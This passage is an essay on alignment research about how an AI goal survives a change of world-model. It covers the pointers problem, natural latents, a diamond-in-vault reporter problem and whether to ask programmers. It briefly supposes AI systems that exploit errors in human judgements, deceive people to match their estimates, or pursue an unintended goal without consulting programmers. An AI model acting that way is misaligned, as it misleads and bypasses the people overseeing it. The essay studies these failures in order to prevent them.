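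The kind of uncertainty that remains at that point depends on one's view of ethics. If there is a fact about whether chimpanzees matter, a definition can get it wrong, and the agent should do moral philosophy to find out. If there is no such fact, restating the goal adds something new to it. The two views imply different behaviour, and neither the old model nor the new one contains the answer.

Designers can still separate the borderline cases from the rest of the problem. They could ask how an agent should work out what "carbon" refers to in its new model if carbon had only one isotope, and deal with carbon-14 afterwards. A method that failed even this simpler task would not work for "person".

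### The pointers problem

Carbon and persons have clear examples in the new model, but some of the things people value may have none. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this is a general risk, because human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. Latent variables are those that people infer instead of observing directly. For example, eyes register only light, from which people infer trees, cars and the happiness of others. People also care about the real values of these variables, and most want others to be happy, not merely to look happy.

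Wentworth represents a person as a Bayesian agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function u, using its own model of the world. If an AI tries to help this person by maximising their estimate of u, it will exploit the errors in that estimate. In one of his examples, an AI asks someone to rank pictures from different possible worlds. The person ranks worlds where mass graves appear on the news low, but doesn't notice a genocide that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept quiet.

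The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions. But people can't predict all the effects of an advanced system's actions, and their models of the world may be unable to represent some of those effects. Premodern people, for instance, may have been unable to think about genetic engineering.

If the AI aims at the real value of u, it has to know what u's inputs are in the world. Wentworth calls the problem of finding which things in the world, or which variables in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do, the pointers problem. He thinks "tree" corresponds to something, since even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, but "ghost" probably doesn't. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, so persuading that person that ghosts are happy would not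 help.

If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions will be as bad as the person's, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

This is a different kind of gap from the one in the open version of the jade order, where two minerals fitted the word equally well. Splitting a plant makes sense only with at least two candidates. With ghosts there is no candidate, so a procedure that assigns probabilities to the available matches would have to treat one of them as correct, though none is.

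### Translation and missing referents

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski 2021) separates several difficulties that readers had conflated. Demski takes Wentworth's main subject to be a mismatch between the person's ontology and the AI's. Even an AI that had extracted a person's values exactly would not automatically know how to pursue them, because they would be expressed in terms that its own model lacked.

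His example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk as if it were a single hidden condition that causes several symptoms. With five symptoms, a model with a hidden cause needs only five links, one to each symptom, while a model without one may need ten, one for each pair of symptoms. The hidden cause is a convenient simplification, but a person who uses it may come to care about it.

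Suppose people want to end depression but can't grasp the ten-link picture, while an AI has that picture but no variable called "depression". Wentworth suggests that the AI should translate, by looking for whatever in its model best corresponds to the human variable. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression is over, or fall back on their cruder model.

Some of this work is empirical or logical. The AI can find out which combination of symptoms people have in mind when they call someone depressed, and it can calculate how each treatment would affect that combination. But Demski points out that there may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to "gracefully fail" instead of using the best one it finds. De Blanc's averaging map can't do this, because it always returns its best match.

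Demski therefore starts from the person's beliefs. People can believe that someone else tracks a variable better than they do. He imagines a psychiatrist, also a philosopher and research psychologist, who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own, even if they didn't understand the theory. Demski proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about. The standard is a correlation between the AI's estimate and the truth, because the AI could match people's estimates by deceiving them. In a comment, Wentworth replied that he had reached a similar view.

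Under this proposal an AI can fail openly, because people may judge that none of its models track what they value. The semantic question remains, though. As Demski says, hidden variables may not objectively exist, so it is partly up to people to decide what would make a model of them more accurate.

He also distinguishes three versions of the ghost case. If someone merely hopes that any ghosts are happy, nothing goes wrong when there are none. In a more serious version, someone is honest and diligent, and refrains from murdering relatives, mainly to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If that person already has settled dispositions about what to value in a world without ghosts, the AI can learn them, and its uncertainty is empirical.

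In the third version, which is the difficult one, the person would be lost without ghosts and would not trust their first reaction to the news. They might keep all their other values, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or keep some and drop others. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose. The AI's uncertainty is logical if careful reflection would lead to one answer. But if different ways of reflecting would lead to different answers, and the person would approve of each, then the person's values don't determine an answer.

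One commenter found such a person contrived, since someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still have most of their reasons for protecting their family. That is probably true for most people, but it is less reassuring about concepts that more of people's values depend on, such as "person" or "choice".

### Natural latents

It would help to know in advance which concepts will survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to work this out from the structure of the world that the concepts describe. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

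Suppose a boulder is either jadeite or nephrite, and someone saws it in half. Let X₁ be the measurements a laboratory could make on one half, and X₂ the measurements it could make on the other. Alice's latent variable Λ has to meet two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that once Alice knows Λ, one half tells her nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either half alone is enough to reveal Λ:

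H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something known.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The boulder's mineral is one, if the halves have nothing else in common. The shape of a crack in one half is not, because the other half doesn't reveal it. "Jade" in the modern sense, which covers both minerals, is not one either. Someone who knows only that the boulder is jade can still learn from one half which mineral the other half is. If the two minerals are equally likely, the halves share one bit of information that "jade" doesn't account for. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. A sample from any part of the container reveals it, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant parts are nearly independent.

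Under their theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's if hers is a natural latent and his satisfies mediation. This is because Alice could read her variable off either half of the boulder, and the halves are independent given Bob's variable. Given Bob's variable, then, her two readings are independent too. But they always agree, and independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so Bob's variable must fix their value.

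The converse also holds, provided that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. Bob could explain the boulder by using the measurements of one half as his latent variable. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if she can determine it from that half alone. Since Bob could have used the other half instead, she must be able to determine it from either half alone.

The theorem allows some error in both conditions. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The two majorities nearly always match, and knowing the second batch of tosses leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

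### What the theorem settles about reference

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible referents before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. If many ordinary concepts are natural latents, an agent that changed its ontology would usually find counterparts for them in the new one.

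The theorem suggests an answer about carbon-14. Let X₁ and X₂ be the chemical reactions of two halves of a sample, and suppose that the old theory of indivisible atoms and the new theory of nuclei predict the reactions equally well. The element is a natural latent in the old theory, so it is a function of whatever variable the new theory uses to explain the reactions. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 react alike, so both translate to "carbon" in the old theory.

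But this answer depends on what the agent observes. If X₁ and X₂ also include weights, the old theory makes wrong predictions about samples of carbon-14. The two theories then make different predictions about the observables, so the theorem doesn't apply. The dispute about which test matters therefore becomes a dispute about which observations to include.

The theorem also doesn't determine which reading of the jade order the instructor meant. "Jadeite", "nephrite" and "either one" are all functions of the boulder's mineral, so any agent that knows the mineral can tell whether the boulder satisfies each reading, and all three translate perfectly. Lewis's appeal to eligible properties left the same question open. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the "hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". Natural latents narrow the list of possible referents,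 but they don't provide a rule for deciding which one a word refers to.

The theorem also makes substantial assumptions about the agents. They must agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and each must have a variable that explains everything the parts have in common. A suitable natural latent must also exist, and one does not always. Agents usually adopt a new ontology because it makes better predictions, but the theorem assumes that the old and new ontologies make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the theorem can still apply wherever the old theory was already right, as Newton's theory is for most everyday purposes. Small disagreements about the observables can still break the guarantee, although a variant of the theory based on Solomonoff induction tolerates them.

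### Results and criticism from 2026

A weaker condition than redundancy is easier to test in real data. It requires only that someone who has examined one half of the boulder would learn nothing more about the latent variable from the other half. The variable may then contain random noise that neither half reveals, so it is called stochastic. A variable that meets the original condition is called deterministic. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too, but two readers then found a fatal flaw in the proof.

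In August 2026 Lorell proved the result with the help of language models, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. The total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and it cannot be lower than about 1.95. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of 1.77 bits, more than the single bit that separates jadeite from nephrite. A factor of 96 allows less than a tenth of a bit.

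The proof makes natural latents easier to find, but it doesn't show that the concepts people value are among them. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for mostly using easy examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes working carefully through a more varied list that includes oranges, a particular dog, monogamy and consciousness.

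Readers suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is natural, because rocking chairs, stools and airline seats are alike only in that one person can sit on them. Another asked about "honesty". People who set out poisoned ant bait deceive the ants, but few would call them dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as partners in communication. If so, a superintelligent AI might not think that honesty applied to its dealings with humans. These examples suggest that some concepts, possibly including "person", group things by their purpose or by how people judge them. They don't refute the theory, since somebody might yet find the right observables for "honesty", but so far the theory is best supported where the semantic problem was least serious.

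### Whether a safety guarantee needs a true boundary

Designers who can't anticipate every new ontology might want an automatic method for finding their concepts in a learned model, and a guarantee that the method is safe. People disagree about whether such a guarantee makes sense if the concepts have no exact boundaries.

The dispute concerns an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only easy cases, such as when the AI operates a single piece of machinery. An acceptable method must produce a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes", though it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter must also correctly answer "yes" at least once outside the easy cases.

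Sceptics argue that this modest standard would have an extraordinary consequence, because a small set of easy examples could settle how to apply "diamond" everywhere. Every "yes" is correct, so the designers could add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor and reporter, and repeat. If they could always find a suitable predictor, they could continue until they had covered every case.

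The sceptics doubt this because they think that extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ is in perfect condition, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A reporter should not call this dog healthy, yet a mirror-image diamond in the vault is as good as the original. It is unclear how a method trained only on factual questions could have learned this difference. The sceptics have not proved that such a method is impossible, or that the repeated process would reach every case.

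The argument assumes that every case has a true answer. The sceptics defend this by saying that without a true boundary there would be no fact for the reporter to get right, so it is hard to see what a safety guarantee could promise. A critic replied that this is a large assumption. It implies that human intuitions about diamonds already settle every case, which is most of what was in doubt. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, the reporter could answer "ambiguous". A planner could then choose only plans for which the answer was clearly "yes". Another critic objected that the sceptics first excluded ambiguous questions and then complained that the method would have to answer them.

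A reporter that stops at unclear cases still has to identify which cases are unclear. The sceptics argue that this also requires knowledge of human values, as the dog example shows.

The critics have the stronger argument about boundaries. A guarantee can require the reporter to say "yes" only if the answer is "yes" on every admissible sharpening of the question. Such a guarantee is definite even if no single sharpening is correct. It also suits concepts whose boundaries move. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that high-level concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries in the history of inquiry, and sometimes split or merge when explanations improve. But someone still has to specify which sharpenings are admissible, and the sceptics are right that this requires knowing what people care about.

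Keeping to clear cases also sacrifices more for some goals than for others. A diamond maker that avoids carbon-14 gives up about a trillionth of the carbon on Earth. For an agent that must not harm persons, the safe policy is to protect everything that might be a person, including chimpanzees. That could require large sacrifices, and it doesn't settle what to do if protecting chimpanzees would mean leaving beings that are clearly persons in danger.

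### Asking the programmers

The technical tutorial that poses the diamond problem recommends that an agent ask its programmers when it finds several possible matches for its goal in a new model, especially if the matches call for different strategies. The tutorial advises against treating the matches as uncertain candidates and maximising the average.

Maximizing expected utility often leads to the same choice, because the information in a reply is valuable, but not always. Suppose the agent searches its new model for things bound to four others of the same kind. It finds crystals, which it considers 99 per cent likely to be what the programmers meant, and a type of computer record linked to four similar records. It can make 10 units of crystal or 10,000 of the records. Asking would take a tenth of its production time.

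| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make crystals | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Make records | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 |
| Ask, then make the right one | 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 9,000 = 98.9 |

An agent that maximises the average fills its computers with records without asking the programmers, although it is 99 per cent sure that the records are worthless. This would be a reasonable gamble if its probabilities were reliable and a unit of each match mattered equally. However, the 1 per cent may reflect only how well the records fit a description, not evidence of what the programmers wanted. If the right figure were 0.01 per cent, making records would be worth 1 and making crystals almost 10. A firm rule to ask protects the designers from such errors. It also lets the programmers answer that neither match is right, which the average doesn't allow for.

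The empirical account most clearly supports the advice to ask the programmers what they meant. The programmers of a diamond maximizer know that they did not mean computer records, so their answer gives the agent evidence about a fact it does not know. On the logical account, asking is worthwhile only if the programmers have done more of the calculation than the agent or can make a good guess at the result.

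On the semantic account, if the programmers never meant anything in particular about carbon-14, their answer is a stipulation. Following it serves the goal only if the goal gives them the authority to settle such questions. Otherwise, Caprice would forbid the agent to wait for their arbitrary answer. Programmers who want to be asked about such cases therefore have to build that authority into the goal. This seems unobjectionable for diamonds, since the programmers ordered them, but it is much less obvious that a few programmers should decide whether chimpanzees are persons.

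### Finding the programmers

"Programmer" is also a concept in the agent's ontology. If the old model described programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, an agent that now believes only in quantum fields may be unable to find any programmers to ask what its goal means.

One suggestion is to identify the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. This definition could survive a change in the AI's model of physics, as long as the new model still represents causes. But code has many causes, including the programmers' teachers and the company that paid them. Christiano also identified the risk that distant superintelligences could simulate many AIs with the same observations as this one. The AI might then conclude that one of these superintelligences was the most probable cause of its observations, which could lead it to defer to the wrong party.

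The regress is less damaging if the agent can still recognise some clear cases. It only needs to find one person who is definitely a programmer, and can then ask that person about unclear cases, such as a digital copy of a programmer or someone who left the company last year. Designers then have to carry over only the concept of a programmer reliably, rather than every concept the goal mentions. For that one concept they need a method that works without asking. They could inspect the agent's model to check that it has found the right people, but they would have to do so again each time its ontology changed.
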